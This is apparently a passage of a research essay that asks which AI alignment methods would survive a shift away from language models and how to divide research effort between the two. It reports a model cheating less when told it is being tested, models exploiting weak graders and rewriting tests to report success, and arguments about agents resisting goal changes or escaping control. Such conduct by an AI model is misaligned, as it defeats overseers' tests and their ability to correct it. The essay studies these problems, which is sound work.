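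All of these comparisons changed the architecture but kept the training data and objective much the same. They are good evidence about a change like the one from recurrent networks to transformers, but much weaker evidence about a new paradigm. The history of the tools is more encouraging, because some of them were in use before transformers existed. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) describes researchers using probes on image networks and analysing the errors of an LSTM.

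Probes and steering should work on most neural networks, because they need only recordable activations and labeled examples. They could probably be applied to LeCun's world models. However, a probe can find only what a system represents, and different systems may represent the world differently. For example, the items that Balestriero and LeCun's text encoder represented as most similar only partly matched those in an image model. A probe could also become outdated if the system kept learning after release.

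Program synthesis could make interpretability easier. If the system's output is a short program, people can read it directly. They would still need probes or similar tools to interpret the neural network that suggests which programs to try, but interpreting the network might matter less because people could check the program before running it.

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests would carry over to any system that people can give inputs to and observe. However the system is built, if it behaves well in all of n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand tests without a failure therefore put the rate below about 0.3%, which still allows almost 3,000 failures in a million uses.

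That calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in normal use, which may not be true of Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that made cheating easy. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

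This is a tentative result from one task, but it fits other findings by peralice. Across a set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed grader, and seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. A developer who looked only at the tasks designed to tempt it would have thought it much more honest than it was.

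Anthropic combines behavioural tests with interpretability to look for test awareness. According to cheema, an investigator examines the model's internal states in each conversation, and a judge model rates whether awareness of the test affected a choice. This way of addressing a weakness in behavioural testing therefore depends on interpretability tools that might need rebuilding for a new architecture.

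A small system that had never read about AI evaluations might be worse at recognising them, which would make its test results more trustworthy. It would need new tests, though. A brain-like agent could learn about tests from experience, and its test results would go out of date as it kept learning.

### Debate and other kinds of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means helping people judge work they can't easily check themselves. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. It relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

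In an idealised version with perfect players and a judge who can check only short arguments, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. A judge who hears only one argument can settle the problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

This result doesn't depend on what kind of system the players are. The first experiment used two search programs and no language. The programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 89% of the time after seeing six pixels chosen this way, compared with 59% for six random pixels.

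Debate would carry over to fewer kinds of AI system when the questions are harder, because the judge has to be able to follow the arguments. Language models can put their reasons into words, even if the stated reasons aren't always the real ones. A system that planned in embeddings might find an excellent plan but be unable to explain it, and the debate would then favour whichever side was easier to explain.

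Byrnes has a more basic objection to using AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Suppose an agent has spent six months building a company and learning continually from experience. A supervisor checking one decision in a thousand would first have to learn most of what the agent had learned, so checking a few decisions would take nearly as much work as checking all of them. The supervisor's own aims might also change as it learned.

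Byrnes added in 2025 that language models were trustworthy enough to supervise but not capable enough to make a big difference. They are much more capable now, but much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, which by Byrnes's argument makes them less trustworthy. The objection is weakest where a supervisor can check a result without any information about the system that produced it, as a computer can with a mathematical proof.

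### Theory and formal guarantees

The main argument for theoretical alignment research is that a theorem about all systems with a given property applies to any new system that has it. This argument is strongest if the next approach looks nothing like a language model. The usual objection is that results broad enough to cover every system are too abstract to help anyone build a particular one.

Assistance games, which Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped to develop, illustrate both points. In an assistance game, a machine tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is, and it treats the person's behaviour as evidence. Suppose a robot is considering an action with value U to the person. It can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If the person knows U and chooses correctly, then

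E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the expected value of the better option between acting and switching off. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting is then worth 1 on average, switching off is worth 0, and letting the person decide is worth 7 if they always choose correctly. Deferring is still better than acting if the person chooses wrongly up to 46% of the time. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as long as it remains uncertain and wants what the person wants.

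The calculation applies equally to a neural network, a logic program or a brain-like agent. But it starts with a machine that already has the right kind of uncertainty and the right aim, and nobody knows how to train a network to have them. Programmers would face much the same problem writing a reward function for Byrnes's brain-like agent.

Learning theory provides guarantees about how fast a system improves, often by bounding its regret, the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. For many algorithms, total regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. Such results usually assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. That assumption fails for the errors that matter most in safety, such as an agent copying itself out of its developer's control or rewriting its own reward function. Byrnes also singles out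 irreversible actions, because correcting the system afterwards is too late.

Agent foundations, a field that MIRI did much to establish, studies what it means for an idealised agent to have goals, reason about itself or accept correction. A well-known argument in the field is that an agent will resist changes to its goals, because a version of itself with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent works, but it does assume that the agent cares only about outcomes. Byrnes thinks a superintelligent system could also care about how it acts, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend. If so, the argument covers fewer systems than it appears to, and researchers would need to examine a particular system to know whether the argument applied to it.

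Verified specifications are the closest of these methods to engineering. Developers write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and specify precisely what must never happen, then prove that the system's actions never cause it in that model. For example, they might prove that a reservoir's controller never lets the water rise above a certain level if no more than 50 cubic metres a second flows in. The proof would hold for any AI whose commands passed through that controller, but it would not cover a storm that brought in 80 cubic metres a second.

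Proofs are becoming much easier to get because AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs of very hard theorems, but it is still difficult to state what should be proved. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harming people, or a model of the world accurate enough to show that a general-purpose agent will never do so. Verification is therefore most promising for narrow tasks with clear physical limits.

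Theorists can reply that preparing for an unknown system has to start with something general, because nobody can run experiments on it yet. Recent history gives them some support. In the 2010s they often warned that an AI would satisfy the literal wording of its objective in ways its designers didn't intend. The warning came to look outdated because language models usually interpret requests with common sense. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then brought the problem back. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests can replace them with code that always reports success. The older work correctly described a failure in systems that nobody had foreseen, but it didn't provide a reliable way to prevent that failure.

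In this table, "works" means about as well as on today's language models.

| Method | What it needs | Steady efficiency gains | Reallocated compute | Low-compute paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training and written principles | Human concepts and behaviour from pretraining | Works | Probably weaker with heavier reinforcement learning | Fails for a learner that doesn't imitate people |
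| Reading the chain of thought | Necessary reasoning in readable words | Works | Weaker if the text becomes less legible | Fails if the system reasons in numbers |
| Probes and steering | Activations that people can record, and labelled examples | Works | Works | Probably works on neural networks, after retraining |
| Circuit analysis | Detailed knowledge of the architecture | Works | Works | Needs much new research |
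| Behavioural tests | The same behaviour in tests and in use | Works | Weaker if models recognise tests more often | Works with new tests, but results may expire |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | A trustworthy judge and arguments it can follow | Works | Works best on checkable tasks | Doubtful for systems that can't explain themselves or keep learning |
| Assistance games, learning theory and agent foundations | A system that satisfies the theory's assumptions | Little direct use so far | Little direct use so far | Still valid, but equally hard to apply |
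| Verified specifications | A precise specification and an accurate model of the surroundings | Works for narrow tasks | Works for narrow tasks | Works for narrow tasks |

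## Dividing effort when the next approach is unknown

The alignment methods that work best on language models could fail on a different kind of system, and the more general methods are of little direct use so far. Anyone with a limited number of researchers therefore has to divide them between studying systems like current ones and preparing for systems nobody has built. Much of the disagreement over how to divide them is about when advanced AI will arrive, because the longer it takes, the less likely it is to resemble current models.

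### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues that research on a particular danger is usually worth more when it is done later, because people see distant problems less clearly. Someone might spend ten years on one way of making AI safe and then find that the danger came from another part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later.

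Other work benefits from an early start. A field heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. Skills and political influence last, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer. Ord suggests that an early hour spent recruiting people and building a movement could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also can't start until earlier research is finished. Ord was least sure about this last point, since the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

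On this view, someone worried about AI in 2014 should mostly have trained people and raised money, and left the technical work for later. The advice has held up in one respect, because the transformer didn't exist until 2017 and detailed plans for aligning the systems of 2014 would not have accounted for it. But Ord relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Anyone who used that date to put off technical work until the 2030s would probably have started too late.

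Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this kind of objection, and Ord added it to the end of the essay. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) points out that if AI arrives early, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person makes more difference. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a few powers of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, x. An extra unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x. If a problem will receive ten times as much work, one more researcher raises the chance by a tenth as much.

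Cotton-Barratt compared work for AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (L, for later):

value of S work / value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, and r is the total work each problem would receive. The median ratios from estimates by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r, which multiply to 3.3. Preparing for early AI therefore looked about three times as valuable as preparing for late AI, even though late AI seemed more than four times as likely. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, favoured preparing for late AI by a factor of 1.5.

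The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest figures for the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both kinds of work deserve attention, and that separate projects for each scenario might do better than one strategy meant to handle both.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord accepts the case for hedging against early AI but suspects that specialists may already be overdoing it. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Writing a book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students. He also recommends less enthusiasm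 for plans tailored to today's world, since AI's core technologies may have changed by 2035. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that work aimed at early AI still has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

### Preparing for systems like the present ones

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for studying current methods. He called AI "prosaic" if it could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and argued that prosaic AI alignment should probably be the largest part of the field. He put the chance of building such an AI at more than 10%, a figure that was cautious even then and now looks far too low.

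Researchers can start on prosaic AI now, because they can already write programs of roughly the right kind and experiment on them. Christiano argued that they lose little by not knowing the details. If the most likely design has probability q, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/q. For example, if the most likely design has a 40% chance, a researcher who bets on it makes at least 40% as much progress on average as one who knew the answer, so knowing would speed up the work by a factor of at most 2.5. This argument works well for a choice among known designs, but it is much less reassuring about an approach that nobody has thought of, since nobody can bet on it.

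Christiano also expected some of the work to carry over, because any successor would probably share techniques with current systems. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that soon was also more likely to be prosaic. If aligning prosaic AI proved impossible, strong evidence of that would help persuade developers and governments to coordinate.

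Events have mostly supported Christiano's bet. Preference training, which he later helped develop, is now standard for language models, although it might not carry over to a learner that doesn't imitate people.

### Preparing for something else

Researchers in agent foundations tried to choose problems that would matter whatever form AI took. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's criteria in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A problem had to allow immediate progress, be specific to alignment, and be too dangerous to leave to an AI. It also had to be neglected, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial but which many people were already working on.

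Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the value of theory with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a chess position, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't determine what comes next. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that works back through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but the idea made clear what practical shortcuts needed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone built a dangerous system. They accepted that early work might prove irrelevant but thought making no preparations was riskier.

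It is hard to know in advance which theory will be needed, though. *Agent foundations* describes agency as "substrate-independent", meaning that it doesn't matter what an agent is made of, but says it is still unclear which mathematical objects describe it. Critics add that the early work assumed a system's model of the world would be separate from a fairly short, readable procedure for making decisions. A language model mixes the two in one network, so work intended to suit any method suited some much better than others.

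Byrnes takes a different kind of risk by preparing for a single alternative. If a brain-like system could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks, there would be no time to start safety work after seeing it. An objection based on Christiano's argument is that researchers can't experiment on such a system or be confident that anyone will build it. But the same uncertainty keeps most people away, so each person who does work on it may contribute more. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their current models behave, but not to study a rival design that doesn't exist.

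Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule favoured work on current methods when hardly anyone was preparing for early AI, but it may favour work on the alternatives now that large companies employ people to align language models.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a plan to spend about half of its research time on a new programme for AI that arrived fairly soon and descended from existing machine learning. The other half would stay with agent foundations, which assumed less about when and how AI would arrive. MIRI (2024) later judged that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and moved its focus to informing policymakers and the public. Splitting effort between two programmes gives no protection if both need more time than is left.

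### A small model

Suppose programme A depends on current methods and programme B doesn't. The values below are invented and could stand for any measure of reduced risk.

| | No shift | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 1 |
| Programme B | 4 | 6 |

If the chance of a shift is p, the expected values are

A = 10 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

B = 4 × (1 − p) + 6 × p

If the probability of a shift, p, is 20%, programme A is worth 8.2 and programme B is worth 4.4. The two are worth the same at p = 6/11, or about 55%, so someone who could support only one should choose A unless p is higher than that.

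A whole field can support both, and the first researchers on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. If returns grow with the square root of effort and the two values add, a field that gives B a share s of its effort gets a total of

A × √(1 − s) + B × √s

This is highest when

s = B² / (A² + B²) = 4.4² / (8.2² + 4.4²) ≈ 22%

The total is then 9.3, compared with 8.2 if everything goes to A. If returns are logarithmic, which Cotton-Barratt considered more realistic for problems of unknown difficulty, the best share is B / (A + B), or 35%.

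| Chance of a shift | Value of A | Value of B | B's share, square-root returns | B's share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | 14% | 29% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 4.2 | 18% | 32% |
| 20% | 8.2 | 4.4 | 22% | 35% |
| 40% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 36% | 43% |
| 60% | 4.6 | 5.2 | 56% | 53% |

B gets 14% even when a shift is impossible, because it is still worth 4 and the first researchers to work on it achieve a lot. So most of the 22% is not a hedge against a shift. If B were worth nothing without a shift, its best share at p = 20% would fall to 2%. People who disagree about agent foundations may therefore disagree more about whether the theory would help with companies' current systems than about the chance of a new paradigm.

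An individual researcher's best choice also depends on how others currently divide their effort. If B received 5% of the effort, an extra researcher would add about 2.3 times as much there as in A, even though A is the better programme overall.

The right value of p is uncertain. Any change that made current alignment methods useless would count, whether or not it reduced the need for compute, so the relevant base rate is the chance of a change of approach. Based on a count of past changes, that chance is 25% to 44% over ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the language model within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within five. Those estimates are based only on how long language models and deep learning have lasted so far. Some changes of that size would leave many current methods usable, which is a reason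 to use a lower p.

### What the model leaves out

The model adds the two values together, which assumes that each programme reduces a separate part of the risk. If either programme would be enough by itself, the combined effort fails only if both do. Two programmes that each have a 50% chance of success give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Both could fail if developers were in too much of a hurry to use either.

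It also assumes that people must choose before they know whether a shift is coming. With enough warning, they could work on A now and move to B later. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI companies will stay with language models while scaling works and try other ideas only after it stalls, so a stall would be a warning. But the warning could be short. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to scale up, whereas today's companies could give a new method huge amounts of compute almost immediately. If B needs eight years of sequential work and the warning comes two years before the shift, waiting for it would leave three-quarters of the work undone when the shift happens. If a small group kept working on B, some of that work would already be done when the warning came.

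Transferable skills make A a safer choice. Someone who has spent years designing behavioural tests for language models would know a lot about testing their successor. If that knowledge made A worth 4 instead of 1 after a shift, the break-even probability would rise from 55% to 75%, but B's share in the best division of effort would fall only from 22% to 20%.

Actions that can't be undone are a bigger problem. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that progress on their agenda might make it easier to build intelligent systems in general, and research on how the brain learns could do the same. If published work on B helped somebody discover a low-compute approach, it would raise p and could make B's value negative, and nobody could withdraw the idea. B's researchers therefore have reason to review results before publishing them, and to prefer questions about what goals a system should have over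 questions about how it could learn faster.

### Thresholds and the people who enforce them

Governments can apply the same reasoning to their rules. A compute threshold resembles programme A, because it is useful under current methods but would be nearly worthless in a low-compute paradigm. Trained inspectors, secure testing facilities and a legal power to demand information resemble programme B. They are closer to what Ord calls general-purpose resources, which people can redirect if they find they prepared for the wrong danger.

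Here the two programmes support each other, because a threshold gives staff work to do before any shift away from scaling. Suppose a regulator hires fifty people to question developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the threshold later becomes useless, those people will still know how to test a model and whom to call at each company. A government that waited for a perfect measure of danger would not have these staff when it needed them.

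Some measures may do more harm the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. Ord warns that if it arrives in 2035, American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. A control that helps for three years could then leave the United States with less influence over the supply chain than it had before.

An office required to enforce one compute threshold may defend that threshold long after it has stopped identifying dangerous systems. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring the office to find dangerous AI by whatever measure works at the time.
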